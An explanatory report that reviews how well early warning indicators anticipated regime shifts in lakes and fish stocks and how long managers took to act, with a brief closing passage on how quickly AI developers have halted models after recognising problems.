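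The researchers also expected a bloom, because they had enriched Peter Lake before at the same dose. An alarm confirmed what they already had reason to believe, and a false one would only have ended the experiment early. A manager who shuts down a business on a false alarm loses much more and will hesitate longer at the next one. Few managers have a reference lake like Paul Lake nearby, and without one they would have to work out from a single record whether a rise in variance came from the nutrients or from a windy month. Carpenter and colleagues made a similar point about the bass experiment, in which they had raised the pressure slowly, sampled often and kept a reference lake. They called these ideal conditions for detecting a warning and said that meaningful changes may be hard to identify elsewhere.

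Pace gave a similar caveat, telling UVA Today that warning systems can help manage blooms "if rapid reductions of nutrient inputs or treatments for algae are possible". A treatment that kills the algae could help a manager who cannot cut nutrients in time, though it would leave the phosphorus in the lake. Pace added that "it would be better to reduce nutrient inputs from the start" and so prevent blooms. A manager who leaves nutrient levels high and relies on alarms must be ready to act within days every summer, and one missed alarm is enough to allow a bloom.

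## Warning indicators tested on monitoring records

In the Peter Lake experiments, researchers had daily data, a reference lake and a change they had caused themselves. Most agencies have only counts or measurements taken once or twice a month for decades, usually for other purposes. Several teams have gone back through such records to see whether the indicators would have given a warning.

### Deciding which waters had shifted

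How well warning indicators perform depends partly on what counts as a shift. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, assembled plankton counts from nine lakes: Kasumigaura in Japan, Kinneret in Israel, Loch Leven and Windermere in Britain, Mendota, Monona and Washington in the United States, and the upper and lower parts of Lake Zurich. The records covered 15 to 41 years, sampled weekly to monthly. The team averaged the counts for each genus by month and by year, and treated each lake's algae and zooplankton as separate communities.

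They then looked for critical transitions, meaning shifts caused by a fold like the one described in the first section. A community had to pass four tests:

- Its total density jumped between two neighbouring years, so that a broken curve fitted the record better than a smooth one.
- Its density also jumped when they plotted it against an index of water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus, so a small change in conditions went with a large change in plankton.
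- Its densities clustered around two values instead of one.
- The same conditions went with two different densities at different times, which is a sign of hysteresis.

Only four of the 18 communities passed the tests for a critical transition: the zooplankton of Kasumigaura and Monona and the algae of Kinneret and Washington. In each of these lakes, the other community failed. Lake Mendota failed even though earlier studies had reported a regime shift there, and Monona's zooplankton passed although no shift had been reported in that lake. A shift can pass the fourth test only if conditions eased afterward, so some of the rejected shifts may also have been critical transitions. O'Brien and colleagues call their classification a best guess.

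Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, relied instead on expert knowledge, choosing five lakes where ecologists had already documented a sudden, lasting change and understood its cause, then picking the species or measurements that the cause should affect. Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, took 126 records of plankton, fish and birds from British lakes and the North Sea, averaging 39 years in length. They looked for turning points, where a population's trend changed between rising, falling and level.

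### How often the alarms were right

O'Brien and colleagues compared three types of indicator. Single-variable indicators, such as variance and autocorrelation, use the record of one genus. Multivariate indicators combine the records of all genera in a community. The third type is EWSNet, a neural network that its developers trained on simulated records with and without a transition.

The team tried two alarm rules for the first two families. The first used a rolling window covering half the record and sounded an alarm when the indicator's Kendall's τ was higher than in 95% of shuffled versions of the same data. The second used an expanding window, which keeps old observations as new ones arrive, and sounded an alarm when the indicator rose more than two standard deviations above its running average at two or more time points.

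The test used 44 records from communities heading for a critical transition and 242 from communities that were not. Multivariate indicators with an expanding window did best, classifying 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data. Single-variable indicators with an expanding window came close, at 57% and 67%. All four estimates are uncertain enough to be consistent with 50%, the accuracy expected from a coin toss. Single-variable indicators with a rolling window, the method most earlier studies used, classified only 29% of cases correctly with yearly data.

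The table lists correct and false alarms separately for EWSNet and for the indicator that performed best across both kinds of case. That indicator tracks the combination of genera with the strongest autocorrelation. EWSNet has two versions, one for records rescaled to the same range and one for records that are not rescaled.

| Indicator | Data | Alarms before a critical transition | Alarms with no critical transition coming |
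|---|---|---|---|
| Best multivariate indicator | Monthly | 62% | 51% |
| Best multivariate indicator | Yearly | 70% | 48% |
| EWSNet, not rescaled | Monthly | 92% | 80% |
| EWSNet, not rescaled | Yearly | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Monthly | 12% | 23% |
| EWSNet, rescaled | Yearly | 8% | 3% |

If one lake in ten is heading for a transition, only about 12% of the best multivariate indicator's monthly alarms and 14% of its yearly ones would be right, compared with 10% for lakes picked at random. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that EWSNet has some merit if missing a transition does more harm than acting needlessly. But a manager who acted on every alarm from the version that catches 92% of transitions would also act in four out of five of the lakes that were not approaching one, which is close to acting in every lake without an indicator.

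The team chose the method of removing trends and seasons that worked best on the lakes known to have shifted, so the results overstate how well the indicators work. But they also counted an alarm as false when it preceded an abrupt change of a different mathematical form. This probably understates the indicators' value to a lake manager, who would want warning of such a change too. The 44 records come from only four transitions, so they amount to far fewer than 44 independent tests.

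Gsell and colleagues calculated autocorrelation, standard deviation, skewness and a spectral density ratio for 16 records. In 14 of them, at least one indicator moved in the predicted direction before the shift, which is no better than chance. The spectral ratio agreed with autocorrelation in all 16 records, as the formulas in earlier sections suggest it should, since both depend on the recovery rate. The four indicators therefore behave like three. If each of the three rose or fell at random, at least one would match the prediction in seven records out of eight, or 14 out of 16.

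Their significance tests support this reading. For each of the 64 trends, the team generated 200 artificial records with no approaching shift and repeated the comparison for every window length. Only three trends differed significantly from those in the artificial records at more than half of the window lengths, and 32 did not differ significantly at any.

Burthe and colleagues defined an alarm as a significant change in the trend of variance or autocorrelation, and counted it as correct if a turning point followed within ten years. In their records, variance gave 16 correct alarms and about 90 false ones, and about 64 turning points had no alarm. So about one alarm in seven was correct, and about one turning point in five had a warning. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with about one alarm in five correct and a warning for about one turning point in four.

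Those shares are no better than chance. The records contain 161 significant changes in variance over 4,926 years of data, or about one every 31 years. If the changes occurred at random, roughly a quarter of turning points would have one in the preceding ten years.

Burthe and colleagues did set a hard test. They counted a population that simply stopped growing as having reached a turning point, though this need not involve any threshold. They also counted an alarm whenever an indicator started or stopped rising. They defend the broad test by noting that in some models the indicators also rise before gradual, reversible changes, a source of false alarms mentioned earlier.

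### How many years of notice

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure lead time, so an alarm they counted as correct may still have come too late. They cut each record before the shift and checked only whether an alarm had occurred by then. Their expanding-window method could trigger an alarm at any point in the second half of the record. With the typical 17 years of data, the alarm could come eight years before the shift or the year before it.

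*Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts* (Lindegren, Dakos and colleagues, 2012) measured lead time for the central Baltic Sea, where the food web reorganised in the late 1980s. Salinity and oxygen had fallen and the water had warmed, and overfishing and nutrient pollution probably contributed. The team used spring records from 1960 onwards for two copepods, tiny crustaceans that feed fish. *Pseudocalanus* declined in the shift and *Acartia* increased. The team dated the shift to 1988 and measured how long before then each method gave a signal. For the indicators based on slowing recovery, a signal was a value outside the 95% range of the indicator's own past values.

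| Method | *Pseudocalanus* | *Acartia* |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation over time | Rose 2 years before, but within its past range | Left its past range only after the shift |
| Autocorrelation over time | Fell, before or during the shift | Fell, before or during the shift |
| Variation between sampling stations | 1 year before | Only after the shift |
| Correlation between stations | 1 year before | 1 year before |
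| Shiftogram | 3 to 4 years before | 2 years before |
| Alertogram | Alert from 1985 | Alert in 1990 |

A shiftogram is a chart made by fitting a model with a break at each year in turn, to show which breaks improve the fit. An alertogram tests whether that improvement is statistically significant. Both methods detect a change in the population itself, not slower recovery. They may therefore have given longer notice for *Pseudocalanus* because they picked up the beginning of the shift, which Lindegren and colleagues describe as gradual and starting in 1985.

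Autocorrelation, the indicator with the clearest basis in theory, moved opposite to the predicted direction for both species. The small sample may be part of the reason. A ten-year window of spring averages contains only ten values, so by the formula in the section on mathematical limits, the estimated autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.3. Even a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 could easily be chance.

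The warning time also depended on what the team already knew. They tested trend analysis, which looks for an acceleration in the rate of change, on records that stopped in 1987. It showed a change in 1986–87, but the signal disappeared when they removed 1987, so an analyst working at the end of 1986 would not have seen it. The shiftogram signal remained when they repeated the test on data up to the shift. However, analysts who can place a break in 1984 using data up to 1987 might not have been able to find it in 1984.

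Taken at face value, a warning of two to four years would be long enough to cut fishing, which is one of the likely causes and can be controlled quickly. It would be too short to reduce nutrients from farmland around the Baltic, let alone restore the inflows of salty water from the North Sea.

Gsell and colleagues measured lead time by deleting the last year of each record, recalculating the indicators, and repeating this until only three years remained. In the same 14 records, at least one indicator had the expected sign between one and more than ten years before the shift. These figures are less informative than they seem, because any trend in the right direction counted, whether or not it was significant. In 17 cases the trend kept the expected sign all the way back to the three-year minimum, so the measured lead time was the length of the record minus three years. A manager could not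 tell from such an indicator when the shift would come.

The date of the shift also depended on what was measured. In Lake Washington, cyanobacteria dropped abruptly in 1973, the water cleared in 1976, and a group of algae called cryptophytes increased in 1977. An alarm in 1972 would have given one to five years of notice, depending on which change a manager cared about. Three of the four indicators changed as predicted for water clarity, but none did for cyanobacteria.

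Burthe and colleagues planned to estimate lead times only if the indicators proved consistent, but the indicators did not. Only two of the 126 records, both from the southern basin of Windermere, showed a significant link between an indicator and a turning point. The indicator changed one year before the turning point for the alga *Staurastrum* and 11 years before it for pike, which was outside the ten-year limit in the main test.

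| Study | Measured lead time? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | No | Only whether an alarm preceded the shift |
| Lindegren and colleagues | Yes, for one shift | 0 to 4 years, depending on method and species |
| Gsell and colleagues | Yes, without requiring significance | 1 to more than 10 years |
| Burthe and colleagues | Only in the two significant cases | 1 year and 11 years |

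### Choosing collapses after the fact

Results from fisheries are more encouraging. Crustacean fisheries in the Gulf of Alaska and the Bering Sea began collapsing in the 1970s. In *Rising catch variability preceded historical fisheries collapses in Alaska*, Litzow, Mueter and Urban (2013) used catches broken down by area to test whether variability and skewness rose beforehand. Their main finding was that variability rose before the collapses. The test is valuable because managers care about large fisheries and researchers have seldom tried the indicators on them.

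Rising variability can also be a side effect of decline, because the same random scatter is larger relative to a smaller average. Lindegren and colleagues suspected this of *Pseudocalanus*, whose relative variation between stations kept rising as its numbers fell. If something similar happened in Alaska, the rising variability would partly reflect the fall in the stock, which a manager could have seen directly in the catches.

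A deeper problem with every study that starts from known collapses is that it can make a warning look more reliable than it is. Suppose a population's recovery rate never changes, but the population collapses if three bad years come in a row, and each year has an independent one-in-four chance of being bad. In records of collapsed populations, two consecutive bad years will precede every collapse, so the pair will look like an infallible warning. But a manager who has just seen two bad years faces only a one-in-four chance of collapse the following year.

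An analyst who tests an indicator only on records that end in collapse learns how often the warning sign came before a collapse, but a manager needs to know how often a collapse follows the sign. O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which Boettiger and Hastings call this the prosecutor's fallacy, after the courtroom error of confusing how well the evidence fits a guilty person with how likely the accused is to be guilty. A chance run of bad years can also look like critical slowing down, the slower recovery from disturbance that the indicators are meant to detect. Bad years in a row resemble one another, which raises autocorrelation, and they lie far from the average, which raises variance. Records that end in collapse contain more of these runs than records in general, so testing only on them makes the indicators look predictive even when no system has lost stability.

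Checking for false alarms requires applying the same rule to waters that did not shift. Gsell and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such records, so their study can't show how often the indicators would have risen in a healthy lake. Lindegren and colleagues studied one shift in one sea, and they note that some of their signals may have been false alarms caused by ordinary variation. O'Brien and colleagues included the 242 records without a critical transition to check for false alarms, which earlier studies had rarely done. They found that the older single-variable indicators often correctly gave no warning for these records, at least with an expanding window.

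Hindsight also affects smaller choices in the analysis, since an analyst who knows the year of the shift can try several window lengths and choose the species that responded most. O'Brien and colleagues tested 16 combinations of methods for removing trends and seasons, and the best choice for each family of indicators raised the chance of a correct answer by 8 to 24 percentage points. A manager would have to choose among the 16 without knowing whether a shift was coming.

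### Better sampling and combined indicators

Defenders of the indicators can reply that these records were a poor test. Gsell and colleagues point out that algae reproduce within days, so a monthly average combines several generations. Autocorrelation between samples is e^(−αΔt), where α is the recovery rate and Δt is the time between samples. For an alga with a return time (1/α) of five days, monthly samples have an autocorrelation of about 0.002. Halving the recovery rate raises this only to 0.05, a change too small to detect. With weekly samples, the same change raises autocorrelation from 0.25 to 0.50.

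More frequent sampling should therefore help with fast-living organisms, and the whole-lake experiments with daily data gave better warnings. The monitoring studies offer little support for this so far. Gsell and colleagues found no difference between fortnightly and monthly records, though both intervals are long for organisms that grow as fast as algae. In O'Brien and colleagues' comparison, the methods were right on average 51% of the time with monthly data and 49% with yearly data. Monthly data made the methods more consistent with one another but not more accurate.

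Requiring two indicators to agree can make alarms more reliable, but it also misses more shifts. Suppose one lake in ten is in danger, and each indicator catches half of coming shifts and gives a false alarm in a fifth of safe lakes. With one indicator, 22% of alarms are right. If a manager waits for two independent indicators to agree, the false alarm rate drops to 4% and 41% of alarms are right, but the pair catches only a quarter of the shifts. Waiting for both also delays the alarm until the slower indicator responds, which shortens the warning lead time.

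Real indicators gain less from being combined because they are not independent. In the five lakes that Gsell and colleagues studied, autocorrelation and the spectral ratio duplicated each other, so their agreement added no information. Autocorrelation and standard deviation rose together in five of the 16 records, when chance would produce four. The 2025 paper on acoustic monitoring advises trusting a signal only when both rise. That rule would have silenced most alarms in these lakes, including most of those before documented shifts. In O'Brien and colleagues' study, multivariate indicators beat single ones by only two to four percentage points.

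Which variables a manager combines may also matter more than how many. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that even in fairly simple models the common indicators can fail to change before a collapse. The loss of stability may affect mainly one combination of species, and a species that plays little part in that combination keeps fluctuating much as before. If the slowing process accounts for 5% of a species' variance at first, a tenfold slowdown raises its total variance by only 45%, whereas the variance of a species wholly governed by the process would rise tenfold. Managers need to know the structure of the approaching collapse to choose the right species, and Boerlijst and colleagues say that researchers often learn it only after the collapse.

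Newer work has not yet settled how well warning indicators work on monitoring data. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes still conclude in their 2026 review that many monitoring programmes yield records too short or too coarse for reliable detection, and that even good records can give ambiguous signals. They expect combinations of several resilience measures to be more robust than any single one, and they advise reading indicators as probabilities that resilience is changing. The lead times for the 2026 eigenvector method in the first section come from simulations, not monitoring records.

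Some founders of the field had already lowered their claims. Marten Scheffer, whose group in Wageningen did much to develop the indicators, commented on Gsell and colleagues' results in the university's magazine, Resource (2017). "A shift can never be predicted because it also involves a coincidental effect," he said. He added that his group now speaks of indicators of resilience, because researchers can still measure whether a system is losing vitality. O'Brien and colleagues also recommend measures of stability that do not assume a fold. Such a measure could justify reducing, as a precaution, a driver that can only be controlled slowly, or help an agency decide which lakes to look after first. Managers could not use it to estimate how many years they have, so they could not compare that time with the required lead time.

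A prospective test would answer the hindsight objection. An agency would fix its alarm rule in advance, apply it to many lakes, publish every alarm and wait to see what happened. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe prospective validation as a critical challenge. O'Brien and colleagues found four critical transitions in about 247 lake-years of data, or about one every 60 lake-years. At that rate, a network of 100 lakes would need about 12 years to record 20 transitions. It would probably take longer, because some of the nine lakes they studied were already known for their regime shifts, so transitions are probably less frequent in other lakes.

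## How long fishery and lake managers take to respond

In the central Baltic Sea, the best methods gave two to four years' notice of a shift in the plankton. Whether that is enough depends on how fast governments act once they have evidence. Fisheries have the clearest record of this, because scientists advise on catches every year and ministers publish the limits they set.

### Northern cod: three and a half years from advice to closure

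*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a background paper for Canada's parliament, reports that the northern cod stock off Labrador and north-eastern Newfoundland yielded about 250,000 tonnes a year in the century before 1950. Trawlers pushed the catch to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and by 1978 it had fallen to 139,000. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977, and the stock began to grow again. From 1984 the government aimed to take about 16% of the fishable stock each year and set the limit at 266,000 tonnes.

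Inshore fishers noticed trouble first. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000, so the total did not fall. The inshore catch was an ambiguous alarm, since by 1990 it had returned to 113,000 tonnes, two years before the fishery closed. In January 1989, with more years of data and new statistical models, federal scientists concluded that the stock was only about two-thirds as large as they had estimated in 1987. Under the 16% policy, the new estimate allowed a catch of 125,000 tonnes. If the inshore decline counts as the alarm, detection took about three years.

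The decision took longer. In February 1989 the fisheries minister set a limit of 235,000 tonnes, intended to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Four days later the government appointed a review panel under Leslie Harris, which reported 13 months later. The panel urged cutting fishing mortality (F, the rate at which fishing removes fish) immediately to 0.30 and then to 0.20. Using the same conversion as for the simulated fishery, this means removing about 26% and then 18% of the fish each year. The minister accepted the panel's basic principles but refused a further cut in 1990 because of the hardship it would cause. According to Oceans North's *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future* (2019), scientists had again advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1990.

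| Year | Limit advised (tonnes) | Limit set (tonnes) | Catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 125,000 | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | 125,000 | 199,000 | 219,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000 (June) | 120,000 (February), closed in July | About 25,000 before the closure |

In 1989 and 1990 the fleets caught 222,000 tonnes more than scientists advised. The spawning stock fell from about 400,000 tonnes in 1988 to between 72,000 and 110,000 in 1992. The minister closed the fishery on 2 July 1992, three and a half years after the advice to halve the catch. That delay alone would have used up all or nearly all of a two-to-four-year warning.

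The closure took effect immediately for most Canadian boats, but Canada could not close the fishing grounds just outside the 200-mile line. Foreign vessels had taken an estimated 48,900 tonnes there in 1991. The European Community did not agree to stop fishing northern cod there until September 1992.

### A two-year closure that lasted thirty-two years

The government expected the stock to respond quickly. The press release on the closure, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Crosbie Announces First steps in Northern Cod Recovery Plan* (1992), gave spring 1994 as the date for reopening the inshore fishery. Cod begin spawning at about age seven, and the plan was to spare the fish then aged five and six until they matured.

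The biologist Jeffrey Hutchings joined the department's Newfoundland office that November. His *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* (2022) reports that a graph in the press release showed the stock growing about tenfold by 1994, which would have required it to more than triple every year. The forecast had not been peer reviewed, and when scientists criticised it at a meeting in Ottawa, they learned that the minister already had the graph in his briefing papers. Hutchings mentions a possible motive: ministers would approve aid for displaced workers only if the closure looked short.

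The stock kept shrinking until 1995, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing, peaked at about 2.5 in 1992–94. At that rate, only 8% of fish aged five and over survive a year, even without fishing. The spawning stock stayed low through the 1990s, grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, stalled until 2024 and reached 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026. The department lifted the moratorium in 2024, after 32 years.

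Part of the improvement comes from a change in the limits used to classify the stock. Canada sorts fish stocks into critical, cautious and healthy zones. For northern cod, the boundaries are 40% and 80% of the biomass that gives the largest sustainable catch. Hutchings wrote that in 2022 the stock had still not risen above the lower limit, but the 2026 assessment puts that year's stock at 1.2 times the limit. The department acknowledges that, as it lowered the limits, the stock's status improved more than its biomass did. It now gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the healthy zone. Oceana Canada objects in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) that the same amount of fish counted as critically depleted a few years ago.

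The catch limit for northern cod has risen quickly since the reopening, from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 (Sustainable Fisheries UW, *Northern cod quota controversy*). Fisheries and Oceans Canada announced a limit of 59,000 tonnes in June 2026 (*Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent*, 2026). Foreign and recreational catches bring the total above 65,000 tonnes, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). If about 64,000 tonnes are removed each year, the department projects a 44% chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, compared with 21% if nobody fished. The chance of a return to the critical zone by then is 5%. These projections assume that capelin, the cod's main prey, stay at recent levels.

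### Western Baltic cod: a decline that managers saw late

Managers of western Baltic cod took longer to recognise the problem than to decide what to do. In *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, Möllmann, Cormon and colleagues (2021) looked for abrupt changes in the spawning stock, in recruitment (the number of young fish joining the stock each year) and in recruits per tonne of spawners. They conclude that the stock passed a tipping point in the early 2000s and settled into a state of low productivity. The date is approximate because productivity dropped before the spawning stock did, and in part of their analysis the spawning stock's low period does not start until 2008.

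Fishing mortality had mostly been above 1.0 for decades, which means fishing removed at least 63% of the fish in most years. Yet stock assessments up to 2014 showed a spawning stock above the level at which managers must start reducing the catch. When analysts updated the data, the estimate dropped to a level at which reproduction suffers. Forecasts made two years ahead had sometimes been more than 60% too high. Detection therefore took more than ten years, counted from the shift because there was no earlier alarm.

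European ministers also consistently set catch limits above the scientific advice. Landings generally fell far short of those limits, so the limits did little to restrain fishing. Fishing mortality reached record lows in 2016–18, but the spawning stock did not grow. By then, catches had dropped to less than 10% of their late-1990s level, and half of the fishing boats had gone.

Möllmann and colleagues explain the failure by dividing fishing mortality by recruitment. By this measure, fishing pressure was at a record high, because so few young fish were arriving that even the reduced fishing was heavy for what the stock could produce. The measure has a weakness, because recruitment and spawning stock come from the same assessment model and tend to fall together, so a small stock would show high pressure almost automatically. The researchers also blame warming water, which was associated with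 poor recruitment, and expect any recovery to need low fishing pressure for a long time.

### How stocks responded when fishing fell

Several North Sea stocks recovered after managers cut fishing. Blöcker, Gutte and colleagues (2023), in *Regime shift dynamics, tipping points and the success of fisheries management*, studied plaice, hake, herring, haddock, saithe and cod, treating the latest reform of the European Union's fisheries policy, in 2014, as a natural experiment. Under the reform, managers aim for the fishing mortality that gives the largest sustainable catch of each stock. The experiment is imperfect because fishing mortality had already fallen to or near that target in the early 2000s for every stock except cod.

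The plaice and hake stocks grew to record sizes, though some of the hake had moved in from waters further west. Blöcker and colleagues say that all the stocks except cod responded, but that herring, haddock and saithe responded weakly, with only one peak year for haddock. They estimated the delay between a change in fishing and the matching change in the spawning stock at three years for plaice, four for saithe and five for cod. Recovery also took longer than the decline. Cod stayed below the level at which managers must act, while fishing remained above the target and the water warmed.

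Managers of North Sea herring responded quickly to a decline in the 1990s. *Comparison of two periods of North Sea herring stock management* compares that decline, which began in 1995, with one that began in 1970 from a similar stock size and catch. Managers failed in the earlier case. In the later one, they changed course in 1996, the European Union and Norway agreed on measures introduced in 1997, and the stock had recovered by 2003 without a closure. Decision and implementation took about two years, and the ecological response took about six.

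Managers would like to know sooner than that whether a cut in fishing is working. Clements, McCarthy and Blanchard (2019), in *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, simulated North Sea cod under decades of heavy fishing, then reduced fishing to zero at different rates. They looked for a signal combining rising autocorrelation with a rising spread of body sizes. When fishing fell most slowly, the signal appeared before 86% of recoveries and in 13% of runs with no recovery. It sometimes came more than 40 years before the recovery, so some simulated stocks took at least that long to recover after the cuts began. In real data, signals of this kind appeared for North Sea cod from 2011 onwards but not for western Baltic cod. Blöcker and colleagues, using data up to 2021, found that North Sea cod still appeared to be locked in a low state, so the signals there have not proved reliable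 so far.

### What each year of delay costs

A simple model shows how delay affects the catch and the time needed to rebuild the stock. A fish stock B grows by rB(1 − B/K) a year, where K is its size without fishing and r is its fastest growth rate, while fishing removes FB. With r = 0.2, the largest sustainable catch is 5% of K a year, which the fleet can take when the stock is at half of K and F is 0.1. The stock starts at half of K, but F has risen to 0.3. Managers either cut F back to 0.1 at once or let fishing continue at 0.3 for a time, then close the fishery until the stock is back at half of K.

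| Delay | Stock when the closure starts (share of K) | Length of closure | Catch lost compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 41% | 1.8 years | 1% |
| 3.5 years | 27% | 4.9 years | 8% |
| 5 years | 22% | 6.4 years | 13% |
| 10 years | 11% | 10.3 years | 28% |

The last column shows the total catch over the delay and the closure. A short delay reduces this total only slightly because the fleet takes as much as three times the sustainable catch during the delay. This also makes delay tempting, since fishers lose catch as soon as managers impose a cut but don't feel the losses from waiting until the closure.

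The table leaves out the risk of collapse. Möllmann and colleagues cite evidence that some cod stocks produce fewer surviving young per fish when the stock is small, perhaps because mates are scarce or predators take more of the young. If the stock in the example could not replace itself below 15% of K, it would reach that point after about eight years of delay, and a closure begun later would not bring it back.

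Northern cod also shows the limits of such a model. Given the fishery's delay of three and a half years, the model predicts a closure of about five years, but the actual closure lasted 32. The model holds natural mortality constant, whereas the natural mortality of northern cod rose severalfold just as the fishery closed.

### Lakes after the phosphorus stops

A lake's ecological response can take longer than all the steps before it. Phosphorus in the sediment kept Shagawa Lake from recovering for at least eight years after its new wastewater plant opened. Without phosphorus stored in its sediment, a lake would complete 90% of its adjustment in 2.7 years, at the rate phosphorus leaves the water in Contamin and Ellison's model.

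Phosphorus released from the sediment slows the rest of the recovery. Suppose a lake receives 100 units of phosphorus a year from outside and 50 from its sediment, and the sediment's release falls by 5% a year once the outside supply drops. An 80% cut in the outside supply lowers the total from 150 to 70 units almost at once. The sediment's release then takes 14 years to fall from 50 to 25 units and 32 years to reach 10. Managers would see more than half of the eventual improvement within a few years, followed by decades of slow change.

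Lake Mendota, with its farmed catchment, has long delays at other steps too. Its threshold is so uncertain that managers can't clearly tell when detection is complete. Implementation then means changing how landowners across the catchment manage their soil, rather than fitting one plant with new equipment. After that, the soil takes centuries to respond in Contamin and Ellison's model, compared with the 45 years that managers of the simulated fishery needed to regrow shoreline trees.

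### Rules that cut the catch automatically

A harvest control rule fixes in advance how much fishing to allow at each stock size, so that the catch falls without a new decision when the stock does. The European version uses a trigger biomass. Above the trigger, managers aim for a target fishing mortality, and below it they lower the target. In a common form of the rule,

F = F_target × B / B_trigger

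whenever the estimated stock B is below the trigger. If the stock drops to 60% of the trigger, fishing mortality falls to 60% of its target. The catch, which is roughly F times B, falls to about 36% of what it was at the trigger.

| Part of the lag | Northern cod | Western Baltic cod | Effect of an automatic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 3 years | More than 10 years | None |
| Decision | 3.5 years | 1 to 3 years, with implementation | Removed, if ministers cannot override the rule |
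| Implementation | Immediate for most Canadian boats | Limits too high to restrain fishing | Only if the rule's limits are binding |
| Ecological response | 32 years to reopening | No recovery by 2018 | Shorter only because the cut starts from a larger stock |

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of B. When an assessment overstates the stock by 60%, as some western Baltic forecasts did, the rule starts to cut fishing only once the true stock falls to about 63% (1/1.6) of the trigger. Until then, managers set the catch from the inflated estimate, so the true harvest rate is about 1.6 times the intended one. Setting the trigger higher would offset this, but it would mean smaller catches whenever the assessment is right.

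Canada already had something close to a rule in 1989, a policy of taking 16% of the stock. As soon as scientists corrected their estimate of the stock, the policy gave a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set a higher one. A rule removes the delay in deciding only if the people who would otherwise decide must follow it.

The 2026 assessment of northern cod lists the stock's maximum fishing rate as undefined, so no automatic rule links the catch to the stock's size. Neighbouring stocks went decades without a formal plan. Cod in the northern Gulf of St Lawrence have been in the critical zone since 1990, but their rebuilding plan was not completed until 2024 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2026). In 2025 the stock was at 30% of the size needed to leave that zone. Cod off Newfoundland's south coast have been in the critical zone since 2000, and Fisheries and Oceans Canada reports that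 their rebuilding plan now includes a set procedure to guide the yearly catch limit.

### Declines that fishing did not cause

The delay in closing the cod fishery may have mattered less than it seems, because some stocks decline for reasons that no cut in fishing would have reversed. The 1992 press release attributed the decline of northern cod "primarily" to ecological factors and pointed to very cold water in 1991. The high natural mortality in the 2026 assessment partly supports this explanation. If 92% of the adult fish were dying each year from causes other than fishing, closing the fishery could not have stopped the collapse.

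Hutchings disputes the cold-water explanation. Surface water off St John's was unusually cold in 1991 compared with records since the 1940s, but water at 50 to 175 metres was not. Cod had also lived through longer and colder periods between the mid-19th and early 20th centuries without a comparable fall in catches. He attributes the collapse mainly to overfishing and argues that a small stock is more vulnerable to bad conditions than a large one. The department's 2026 assessment lists both extreme cold and overfishing as factors in the wider collapse of marine life off Newfoundland, and reports that capelin collapsed in 1991.

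A rough calculation suggests that promptly following the advice on catches in 1989 and 1990 would have left the cod stock about 40% larger when the worst years came. Fleets caught 222,000 tonnes more than advised in 1989 and 1990, compared with the 520,000 to 640,000 tonnes of cod aged three and over left in 1992. The estimate ignores growth and natural deaths. The same share of fish would still have died in the worst years, but more would have survived to rebuild the stock.

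Changes in productivity are common across fisheries. Vert-pre, Amoroso and colleagues (2013), in *Frequency and intensity of productivity regime shifts in marine fish stocks*, calculated surplus production (the yearly change in biomass plus the catch) for 230 stocks. For 69% of the stocks, the best explanation included sudden switches between periods of high and low production. Stock size alone was the best explanation for 18%.

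Those percentages somewhat understate the role of fishing. In simulated data where only stock size mattered, the method chose the right explanation 54% of the time. After a correction for such errors, stock size played some part in 69% of stocks and sudden switches in 72%, so the two causes often act together. Vert-pre and colleagues also found no obvious link between the switches and known changes in ocean conditions. The switches could equally come from changes in food, competitors or predators.

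If a stock has become less productive for reasons other than fishing, a strict harvest rule may give up more catch than it later gains. Vert-pre and colleagues cite theoretical studies in which rules that cut fishing steeply at low stock sizes gave up a large share of the catch. Fishers who accept a closure expect bigger catches later, but these may never come. Continuing to fish as before doesn't work either, because a less productive stock supports a smaller catch. Vert-pre and colleagues think that managers can do little to prevent these drops in productivity, but that detecting them early could let managers reduce the catch in time to avoid a collapse.

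Managers rarely know the cause of a decline when they have to decide how to respond. In June 1992 the scientific council of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization, the body that oversees fishing beyond Canada's 200-mile limit, concluded that the cause of the northern cod's decline was unclear. It still advised reducing fishing that year.

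## How quickly AI training and deployment have been stopped

Canada's government took three and a half years to act on the advice about northern cod, but most Canadian boats stopped fishing as soon as it did. AI companies can also stop quickly once they decide to. In several incidents in 2025 and 2026, developers and testers shut down a model or a test within two days of recognising a problem, and sometimes within hours, though recognising it took up to three months.

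An AI model usually runs on computers that its developer controls. The developer can stop its training or capability tests, or withdraw it from users, without waiting for trees to grow or phosphorus to drain away. In the terms used for the simulated fishery, this makes the model a quickly controllable driver. Harm may still remain after a shutdown, because some of the model's effects lie outside the developer's computers.

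### Time to notice and time to switch off

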